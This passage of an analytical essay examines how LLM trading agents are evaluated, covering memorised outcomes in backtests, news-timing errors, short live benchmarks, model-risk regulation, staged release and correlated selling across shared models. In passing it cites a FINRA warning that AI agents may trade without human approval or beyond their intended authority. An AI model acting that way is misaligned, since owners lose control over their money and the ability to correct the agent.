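| Period | Blind return | Named return | Blind beta | Named beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 rally | +7.8% | +9.1% | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 2022 bear market | −3.7% | −9.7% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
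| 2020 crash and rebound | +0.9% | +14.4% | 0.30 | 0.71 |

With the names and dates visible, the model's exposure to stocks in 2022 nearly doubled and it lost 6 points more. If it had used its memory of that year, it should have held less stock. Its exposure rose by a similar amount in all three periods, so the large gain in 2020 probably came from holding more stock rather than from memory of the rebound.

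So a model's knowledge of an outcome doesn't always inflate its backtest results. But it would be risky to rely on this, because the same model with a different prompt, or a more capable model, might make better use of what it remembers.

### Blind runs and masking

In the blind runs, Wang replaces stock tickers with aliases such as S01, dates with day numbers, and prices with an index that starts at 100. Wang also hides the names of companies, well-known executives and products in the headlines. Zhu and colleagues use four levels of masking in their Chinese benchmark: none, names only, dates only, and both names and dates.

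Masking stock identifiers can completely change how a model trades. When Zhu and colleagues gave a model a list of real identifiers and no market data, it placed orders, which must have come from its memory. With masked identifiers, it stayed in cash. But trading from memory had a median return of −0.16%. When the model could research the market with tools, masking hardly affected its return, which was −2.11% with real names and −1.83% with masked ones.

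Zhu and colleagues checked the masking by asking ten models to identify the stock and date behind 200 masked samples. The best model included the right stock in its top five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model identified both the stock and the date (to within seven trading days) more than 1.5% of the time.

This is good evidence that the masking hides individual stocks. It is weaker evidence that the masking works in a stress test, where recognizing the date matters more. An agent that recognizes March 2020 can buy a broad mix of shares near the low without knowing which company is which. A 34% fall in 23 trading days is also much easier to recognize than an ordinary month, and the Chinese data contained no crash like that. Headlines can reveal the period too, since a story about lockdowns would probably identify the spring of 2020 even with every company name removed.

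Xu and colleagues warn that failing to make a model recall something doesn't prove the model has forgotten it, because a different question might succeed. Masking names also changes the system being tested. GPT-5.6 Luna held far less stock in blind runs, so its drawdowns in those runs are probably smaller than they would be in deployment, where it would see real names.

### Models trained only on earlier text

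A cleaner solution is to test a model trained only on text from before the test period. A model trained on text up to 2021 couldn't have been trained on accounts of the 2022 bear market, so the test could leave the real names and dates visible.

This requires reliable dates on the training text. A web page from 2019 that someone edited in 2023 could reveal what happened in between. Testing a system on 2008 data would also require a model trained on far less text than current ones, which would probably make it weaker. The results would then describe that weaker model rather than the one a bank wants to use today.

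Numerical models largely avoid this problem because they cost much less to retrain. Yıldız and colleagues fitted their model on data up to 2020 and tested it on the following years, including the 2022 decline. They still knew what had happened in 2022 when they chose the model's inputs and rules, so some hindsight can remain.

### News at its time of publication

A backtest's inputs can also include news that traders could not yet have seen. Wang's simple news rule went from a profit to a loss once the backtest used correct publication times. Most of the false profit came from 178 headlines published after the market closed. When the backtest matched news to prices by date, the rule seemed to earn 1.03% per trade on these headlines, but with correct times and trades at the next open, it lost 0.08%.

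The same error makes several kinds of news look useful. Wang sorted headlines into 22 combinations of event type and direction, such as good earnings or bad guidance. Five seemed to predict the next day's return when the backtest matched headlines by date, but none did when it used the correct times. About 39% of the headlines with new facts about earnings came out after the close, so the error affects the news that moves prices most.

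When the agents saw the evening's headlines early but still traded at the next open, their returns didn't improve. Their worst five-day loss was 1.1 points larger on average, and larger in 17 of 18 pairs. A timing error can therefore distort a stress result without creating a suspicious profit.

*When Alpha Disappears* (2026) presents a way to measure such errors one at a time. It compares pairs of backtests that are identical except for one timing rule, so any difference in their results comes from that rule.

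However, correct timestamps control only what the backtest shows the model, not what it learned in training. A publication time can also be slightly earlier than when readers could first see the story, which gives the agent a small advantage.

### Live tests

A live test evaluates a system on market days as they happen, with real or simulated money. The model can't have seen the outcome in its training data because the outcome hasn't happened yet. The disadvantage is that a model released next year can't trade the same days live.

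*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The models divided simulated money among 15 US stocks and cash, and traded separately in prediction markets, where people bet on events. On stocks, they returned between 1.8% and 6.3%, while the S&P 500 rose about 5%. Their Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.60 to 2.64. The gap between the highest and lowest Sharpe ratios is smaller than one standard error, so the ranking could be mostly luck.

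The worst day in that test was 10 October, when Tesla fell over 5% and every agent lost money. Most then moved more money into cash. But no model had a drawdown above 3.6%, so the test can't show what they would do in a long decline. Yu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a model's Sharpe ratio in stocks and in prediction markets. They conclude that success in one market doesn't carry over to another, but random rankings in both markets would also produce almost no correlation.

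Qian and colleagues ran their test, Agent Market Arena, in August and September 2025. Four kinds of agent, each run with five different models, traded Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ethereum. Tesla rose 46.9%, an unrealistic 962% when annualised. Only one of the 20 combinations had a better Sharpe ratio on Tesla than holding the stock, and that one earned a lower return. One kind of agent lost the same 29.15% on Tesla with all five models, so its five results are effectively one.

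DeepFund, an earlier live test, was even shorter. According to Qian and colleagues, it covered five US stocks for 24 days.

The best clean test of a falling market replays recent data. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 82 trading days from March to June 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. An equal-weight portfolio of the benchmark's 20 large US stocks gained 0.4% over the period but had a drawdown of 15.2% along the way. All 13 models had smaller drawdowns, between 11.2% and 14.9%.

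The models started with only cash, while the baseline was fully invested from the first day, so an agent that simply bought slowly would have avoided part of the fall. According to the abstract, most models struggled to beat the baseline, but eight of the 13 had higher returns in the results table, by at most 2.1 points. The number of available stocks could matter more, since Kimi-K2 lost 4.6% with five stocks and gained 3.2% with ten. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a four-month test may miss long bull and bear markets.

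There are newer live results, but they have the same basic problem:

- *LiveMACE* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for about 30 days in April and May 2026.
- *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) reports an agent that gained 13.5% on Tesla in May and June while the stock fell 14.7%. On 4 June, its gain had been only 2.0%. The paper warns that rankings over such short periods are unstable.
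- Zhao and colleagues ran PORTBENCH on live data for 12 trading days in July 2026. For a Sharpe ratio, that would mean a standard error of 4.6.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest recent record. Its simulated account gained 34.5% from 11 March to 28 August 2026, compared with 14.4% for SPY, but had a larger drawdown. The account ran on fixed fallback rules during this period. The language model agents traded only in later replays, so the live record isn't evidence about them.

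A large number of agents doesn't make up for a short period either. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which agents traded small cryptocurrencies with real money. That is enough to learn a lot about how users set up their agents and how the agents behave, but the accounts ran for only 21 days, in the same market. The paper correctly groups its uncertainty estimates by day and retracts three of the team's earlier results.

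| Test | Trading days | Sharpe standard error | Market during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 82 | 1.8 | Large US stocks: +0.4%, with a 15.2% drawdown |
| Yu and colleagues | 50 | 2.2 | S&P 500: about +5% |
| Qian and colleagues | 42 for stocks | 2.4 | Tesla: +46.9%; BioMarin: −6.9% |
| *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* | 33 for Tesla | 2.8 | Tesla: −14.7% |
| Jia and colleagues | 119 | 1.5 | SPY: +14.4% |

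A fall in one stock isn't a bear market. When Tesla dropped in May and June 2026, an agent could have handled it by selling its Tesla shares, without having to decide whether to leave the market.

### Long samples or clean samples

Both premises are very hard to satisfy at once. A long sample reduces the role of chance, but it has to include years that the model may remember. A sample from after the training cutoff removes the memory problem, but it is short and rarely contains the right kind of market. Nguyen and Pham's first and fifth standards therefore conflict, since a new model can't have a long record after its training that also covers several regimes.

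The US has had no prolonged bear market since the cutoffs of the models that Wang tested. The vendors give cutoffs between December 2023 and June 2026, so all six models may have memorized how markets moved in 2020 and 2022. The S&P 500 fell about 19% between February and April 2025, after the cutoffs of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but that fall lasted only seven weeks. In 2026, SPY's largest drawdown up to 11 November was 8.9%. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a June 2026 cutoff, so its clean period excludes even the March 2026 sell-off.

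Waiting for a bear market that begins after a model's training cutoff could take a long time. Since 2004, the US has had two long declines, in 2007–2009 and in 2022, or roughly one every 11 years. If declines start at random and a model stays in use for 18 months after its cutoff, there is about a one-in-eight chance that one will begin in that time. By the time the decline ends, the developer will probably have switched to a newer model and will have to start again.

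The study by Zhu and colleagues has the same problem. Only one of its ten short windows came after the cutoff of the model they studied most closely, and the market rose 0.66% in that window. They add that clean periods shrink with each new model release, and that models with different cutoffs can't all be tested on the same ones.

Comparing a model's results before and after its training cutoff is less informative if the market regime also changed between the two periods. If an agent beat the market in 2022 and did badly in 2026, it might have lost the help of its memory, or it might just be worse in rising markets.

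### What a limited test can still establish

When a model may remember the market it is tested on, a bad result is often better evidence than a good one. Memory usually helps in a backtest, so if a model may know how 2022 went and still loses badly, memory probably doesn't explain the loss. PORTBENCH's bad 2022 result is therefore stronger evidence than a comparably good result would have been. This reasoning can fail, though, because names and memories can also mislead a model, as they may have done for GPT-5.6 Luna.

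Narrow claims also need much less data than claims about returns. It could take decades to show that a system improves returns in bear markets, but an evaluator can check within weeks whether it respects a limit on shares. Wang's cash rule reduced the share of money in stocks in all six pairs of runs, but its effect on returns was unclear. Holdings depend directly on the system's decisions, while returns also depend on what happens in the market.

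A short test is also a good way to measure trading costs in a flat market. The loss from these costs is turnover multiplied by the cost per trade, whatever prices do, so a few weeks of trading can be enough for a rough estimate.

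## Deploying without evidence from every kind of market

Clean evidence from a bear market may be years away, but firms already let AI investors trade. The case against this has four premises:

1. An AI investor's results differ from one kind of market to another.
2. Nobody knows which kind of market comes next.
3. Some losses are irreversible for the investor.
4. Results in calm markets don't predict results under stress.

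If all four premises hold, an owner who hands over their savings risks a permanent loss of unknown size. Concluding that nobody should deploy such a system requires a fifth premise, that only evidence can keep the loss bearable. Most of the real disagreement is about this fifth premise, because a small stake or a hard limit might also keep the loss bearable.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is well supported if it is about results, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drawdowns in 2024 and 2020 showed. But some models hardly change their behavior between markets. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily Buy and Sell calls on 24 large US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. Nearly all of Claude's calls were Buys in calm markets, as were 98% when the Nasdaq 100 had fallen over the previous month. DeepSeek's share of Buys dropped from 82% in calm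 markets to 68% after such falls.

A system that always buys is dangerous in a long market decline but easy to assess, because an evaluator can apply a shock to its portfolio and calculate the loss. Missing evidence from some kinds of market matters more for a system that changes its holdings, as Wang's agents did during the Covid crash.

Recent events illustrate the second premise. On 29 September 2026, Robinhood announced trading agents inside its app. By Zhang's figures, the Nasdaq 100 then fell 19.7% between 7 October and 20 November, and Nvidia fell 47.1%. Still, a long-term investor's main uncertainty is probably when a bear market will come, not whether one will. If long declines keep starting about once every 11 years, someone investing for 30 years has a 93% chance of meeting at least one, though that estimate rests on only two declines.

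The third premise is true of a whole pension but mostly false of a small experiment. A portfolio that loses 20% needs a 25% gain to recover, and one that loses 50% needs a 100% gain. An investor who has to withdraw money in the meantime may never get back to the starting point. But someone who puts 5% of their savings in a separate account, with no borrowing, can lose at most that 5%.

The fourth premise is too strong. In Wang's blind runs, the six models' returns in the 2026 rally had a rank correlation of −0.09 with their returns in the 2022 bear market, so doing well in one period did not predict doing well in the other. The rank correlation for their market betas was 0.75. Six models is a tiny sample, but the difference is plausible, because a model that holds stocks in good times often holds them in bad times too. Testing a model in a calm market can therefore provide some evidence about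 its market exposure, even if it provides almost none about its skill.

Skill in one kind of market seems to carry over badly to another. Zhang also tested a rule that combines the three models' calls. Its alpha was +51% a year over the whole sample but −16% a year in the last four months, which included the sell-off.

### Replies to the argument

One argument for deploying anyway is that no strategy has been tested in every market it might face. Nobody who bought an index fund in 2019 had seen how it would perform in a pandemic like COVID-19. Requiring such evidence would rule out all investing, and even cash can lose value to inflation.

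This argument shows that evaluators can't reasonably demand evidence from every possible future, but they can still demand it from every kind of market they know how to replay. The argument would rule out that second demand only if all strategies lacked evidence equally, and they don't. An index fund loses what its index loses, and there is about a century of data on how far share prices fall. An AI investor adds uncertainty about its own decisions to the uncertainty about the market.

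A second reply is that human managers can also lack this evidence. Someone who began managing money in 2010 could have worked for almost a decade without a US bear market, and clients could still hire them. It does seem unfair to hold software to a stricter standard just because it is software.

The comparison with human managers holds only if whatever restrains them also restrains the software. An employer can ask a manager why they hold a stock and fire them for a bad answer, and regulators can ban them. More importantly, one manager's mistake mostly hurts one group of clients, while a mistake in one model could hurt thousands of accounts that use it. The human standard therefore seems fair for one agent at one fund but much less so for a model that half the market uses.

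On the evidence, I think the third reply is the best because it challenges the unstated premise that deployment requires foresight. Small stakes, hard limits and human approval can replace foresight.

 Each of the three safeguards has its own condition.

A small stake limits losses only if it stays small. An owner who starts with 5% of their savings and adds more after every good quarter will have the most money at risk just before a fall. Keeping the stake small also makes a bad bet affordable without improving its average return. If a system beats an index fund by 1 point in nine years out of ten and trails it by 15 points in the tenth, it trails the fund by an average of 0.6 points a year, whether the owner puts in $1,000 or $100,000.

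Hard limits have to be enforced outside the model. Zhang simulated a portfolio that bought $500,000 of stock on each of Claude's Buy calls and never sold. It lost $63.9 million on $544 million of purchases, or about 12%. With at most five open purchases per stock, it lost $0.4 million on $54.5 million, or less than 1%. But the capped portfolio still lost $9.3 million in the last four months, and the cap lowered alpha over the whole sample. Like Wang's cash rules, the cap reduced losses but did not improve the model's decisions.

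Human approval works only if the person has time, understands the trade and sees more than the model's own argument for it. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) describes an experiment that gave 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models. The experiment varied only whether the wording was positive or negative, which affected the models' judgments of drawdowns and client retention the most. Having a person rewrite the prompt to include both sides reduced the bias most, while warning the model about it did little.

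That result supports having people rewrite the input, which is much more work than the tap on "approve" that most apps ask for. An approval screen could use the same idea by showing both "down 18% from its peak" and "up 4% since you opened the account".

The last reply is that waiting wastes money if the system is better than what its owner would otherwise do. How much it wastes depends on the alternative. If the alternative is a cheap index fund, waiting seems to cost almost nothing, since the average alpha in Wang's runs was negative. If the alternative is picking stocks by hand, waiting could cost more. Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026) points out that most people who actively trade individual stocks lose money or underperform, so even a mediocre agent could beat them. However, they could switch to an index fund today without waiting for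 any test.

### What providers disclose

Robinhood's agents are the clearest case of deployment to the public. According to Robinhood, customers pick the model and set the strategy and limits. A planned feature called Loops will repeat an instruction around the clock. This fits poorly with the default setting, which requires the customer to approve each trade, because a customer who is asleep will miss the trade unless they have already turned approval off.

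The announcement describes these controls and the data that customers can buy from 11 companies, but it gives no returns, drawdowns or results by type of market for the agents themselves. This is understandable, because customers write their own strategies and there isn't one system to test. But the firm could still test every model it offers with the same simple instruction in 2020, 2022 and a flat market, and publish the results.

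Robinhood offers free use of OpenAI's "GPT-Luna" until the end of the year. The nearest public evidence of how it might perform comes from Wang's GPT-5.6 Luna agents, which trailed SPY badly in the blind replays of 2020. This evidence is indirect, because the versions may differ and the prompts and tools do, but it is a reason to test Robinhood's product directly.

Institutions are more cautious. Large banks such as UBS and Morgan Stanley are giving AI less freedom than a retail customer can choose with one setting. In November 2026, St. Clair reported that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them employed for a while. Neither reason concerns performance in a bear market, and traders have an obvious interest in keeping their jobs.

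### What the rules require

For 15 years, the main US text on testing financial models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, the supervisor of national banks) issued in 2011. It said that testing should cover a variety of market conditions, including ones outside ordinary expectations. This was only guidance, but it came close to recommending evidence from each kind of market.

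The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the earlier guidance on 17 April. Its passage on testing mentions data from outside the sample and from other time periods, but not a variety of market conditions, which appear later as something to monitor once a model is in use. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but if there is an urgent business need they may use it before validation, with limits on use or closer monitoring. The guidance states that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism".

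More importantly, generative and agentic AI are outside its scope. It covers a neural network that picks portfolio weights but not a language model agent that does the same job. The Federal Reserve leaves controls for such tools to each bank's risk management. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

The OCC (2026) partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework covers market activities and, following an executive order, calls AI "Super Intelligence". It ties the strength of controls to the consequences of a failure, so a simple agent that can trade may need more oversight than a sophisticated one that only drafts text. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that monitoring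 may address both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. That is the right idea for a stress test, but the summary also says that the framework creates no requirements for banks, so it can't require evidence from each market regime.

The US market access rule is binding, but it has a different purpose. The SEC proposed it in 2010, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, to protect brokers' finances, other market participants, the integrity of trading and the financial system. The final rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed credit limits or look like errors. The SEC first enforced it against Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost over $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The rule would probably stop an agent from ordering a million shares by mistake, but it wouldn't stop the agent from losing 40% over a year on orders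 that look sensible.

EU law goes further in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which applies to investment firms whose algorithms decide on orders with little or no human intervention. Before deployment, a firm must test that an algorithm keeps working effectively in stressed markets and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. It must also set limits on prices, order sizes and positions. Every year it must check that its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months. It also needs a kill function that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once.

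| Text | Applies to | Evidence by regime? |
|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance, 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | No, and it excludes language model agents |
| OCC framework, 2026 | OCC examiners | No |
| US market access rule | Brokers with access to exchanges | No |
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Firms that trade by algorithm | Partly: algorithms must work in stressed markets, but there is no limit on losses |

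The EU duties are meant to keep trading orderly, so a system could pass every test and still ruin its owner. The kill function also leaves the owner exposed, because it cancels orders but doesn't sell the shares the system has already bought, which can keep falling.

Securities regulators' recent actions on AI don't fill these gaps. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. FINRA warned in its December 2025 oversight report that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond their intended authority. Neither action introduced a test by market regime. Bank supervisors may do more, because Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that these supervisors are stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

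### A staged release

Since no rule settles the matter, a firm has to decide how to release a system whose evidence is incomplete. A reasonable approach is to raise the stakes in steps:

| Stage | Move on when | Reduce or stop when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay of past rises, falls and flat markets | The system passes a gate set in advance, over a fixed number of runs | It breaks a hard limit in any run |
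| 2. Simulated live trading for about three months | Holdings and turnover stay within the range seen in replay | Orders fail, data arrive late or trades contradict the stated view |
| 3. Limited capital | Real costs match the simulation, and limits hold on volatile days | Exposure leaves the tested range or the loss reaches a set level |
| 4. Wider use | Each increase has its own review | The vendor changes the model, or total orders become large for the market |

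The second stage is for finding faults, not for measuring profit, because three months of returns are mostly noise. For the third, the owner can work backwards from a loss they could bear:

largest stake = bearable loss / assumed loss of the system

If the owner could lose 2% of their savings without trouble, and assumes the system might lose 40% of the money it manages, the stake should be at most 5% of their savings. The 40% is a judgment, and it should be pessimistic if the system has never been through a falling market.

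All four stages of a staged release might happen in a rising market, so a firm could move from $1 million to $1 billion in two years without learning anything about a crash. The firm shouldn't raise the limit just because time has passed. If the market has only risen, the firm has better evidence about costs and faults, but it should still assume a 40% loss in a crash.

The system should return to the first stage whenever its model changes. Vendors often replace their models, and a new one may hold twice as much stock under the same prompt. Morrison Foerster reports that under the OCC framework, a bank may similarly assess each use before deployment and again after a material change.

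### Triggers that sell near the low

The obvious shutdown trigger is a loss limit, such as "sell everything if the portfolio falls 20% from its peak". A limit that is too tight will often trigger even when nothing is wrong with the system. A portfolio with 10% annual volatility and an average return of zero has a better than even chance of a 10% drawdown in any given year, and about a one in twenty chance of a 20% drawdown.

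A looser trigger, by contrast, may go off only after much of the fall is over. The table applies the 20% rule to daily closes of the S&P 500, without dividends.

| Decline | Trigger date | Loss when triggered | Further fall to the low | Change over the year after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | 9 July 2008 | 20.5% | 45.6% | −29% |
| 2020 | 12 March 2020 | 26.7% | 9.8% | +59% |
| 2022 | 13 June 2022 | 21.8% | 4.6% | +17% |

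The trigger would have worked very well in 2008, but in 2020 it would have sold seven trading days before the low. The market fell so fast that the 20% trigger would have sold at a loss of 27%. A 30% trigger would have done even worse that year, selling at a loss of 31.9% on 20 March, one trading day before the low. An investor who did nothing lost another 2.9% the next trading day but had recovered the whole loss by 18 August.

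No choice of percentage fixes this, because nobody knows on the day whether a decline is more like 2008 or 2020. A better design than the simple trigger checks separately whether the system is working properly and whether the owner can afford a further loss. If the system is malfunctioning, the firm should stop using it to make decisions, but the firm doesn't have to sell the shares. It can move the account to a fixed mix that suits the owner, such as 60% stocks and 40% bonds. If the owner can't afford a further loss, the account should hold less stock, even if the system is working perfectly.

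Triggers based on behavior help with the first question, because a jump in turnover or a stock allocation outside the range seen in testing can reveal a fault before losses do. For the second, a cap on stocks is again better than a rule that sells during a panic, and any rule that sells needs a matching rule for buying back.

### When many systems sell together

If enough AI investors react in the same way, their selling moves the price. The discussion so far has left out this effect, and testing a single AI investor can't reveal it.

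Suppose each of 1,000 equal accounts has a 10% chance of selling on a bad day. If they decide independently, about 100 sell, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. If they all run the same model and always agree, there is a 90% chance that nobody sells and a 10% chance that everyone does. A test of a single account would show a 10% chance of selling in both cases.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, an October 2026 paper, models this risk for automated wealth management. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which equals the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same provider. In September 2026, one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot usage, and the index was 0.66. Among businesses that build on AI models, including wealth platforms, three providers had 88% of spending, and the index was about 0.28.

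A simplified calculation shows what these numbers could mean. If accounts with the same provider always act together, and different providers' models act independently:

standard deviation of the share selling = √(p × (1 − p) × index)

Here p is each account's chance of selling. With p at 10%, the standard deviation is 24 percentage points at an index of 0.66 and 16 points at 0.28, compared with about 1 point for 1,000 independent accounts. The lower index is probably more relevant, since most people who use a chatbot aren't asking it to trade. Robinhood's free model could raise the index among the company's customers if most of them choose it.

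*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* makes three assumptions: that platforms share models, that their automated risk controls respond to the same volatility, and that trading activity peaks when markets move because clients open the app then. The risk controls may matter most. A system that targets 10% volatility will halve its stock holdings when market volatility doubles from 10% to 20%. Every system with that rule will sell at the same time, even if they use different language models.

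Using models from different providers might not reduce the correlation between them much. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that in misleading information environments, the language models produced a tracking error five to seven times that of a baseline with only random noise, because the models failed at the same time. If capable models keep converging, a concentration index based on company names will understate the risk.

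Zhang's study offers some live evidence from three models that received their questions separately and didn't communicate. When all three made a call on the same stock, they unanimously chose Buy in 97.0% of cases in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so by the formula for the effective number of tests, they count as about 1.03 independent voters. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model, compared with an expected 64.9% for three independent models of the same accuracy.

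These figures probably overstate the agreement. They cover only the 189 cases in which all three models made a Buy or Sell call, and Zhang doesn't count a Hold as a call. Sells made up 27.5% of DeepSeek's calls, so most of its disagreement must have come when another model made no call. The error correlation is also partly automatic, since models that make the same call on the same stock are right or wrong together. "After a fall" means only that the Nasdaq 100 was down over the past 20 or so trading days, possibly by just 1%. The sample has mostly technology stocks and one serious sell-off.

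Shared optimism may support prices at first, but it leaves many accounts holding the same stocks. If similar risk controls then trigger sales across those accounts, they will all need buyers at the same time. Other traders could also exploit predictable selling. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after rises and sell after falls.

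How bad this gets depends on how much money the systems manage. Suppose every 1% fall triggers sales that push the price down by a further k%. The falls add up to:

total fall = initial fall / (1 − k)

If k is 0.1, an initial fall of 5% becomes 5.6%. If k is 0.5, it becomes 10%. As k approaches 1, the calculated fall grows without limit, so prices stop falling only when other buyers step in. A system with $10 million has a k of practically zero, so a limited release can't detect the problem. A system that was harmless in the third stage of a release could become dangerous in the fourth.

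It would take a joint test to detect whether the widely used systems could together place more orders than the market can absorb. A supervisor could run one by giving all the systems the same simulated shock and adding up their orders. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* calls for similar audits that measure correlation across a whole population of models. The Federal Reserve tells banks to consider how shared data and assumptions could affect several models at once, but only among each bank's own models. A single broker can't run the full test because it sees only its own customers' orders.
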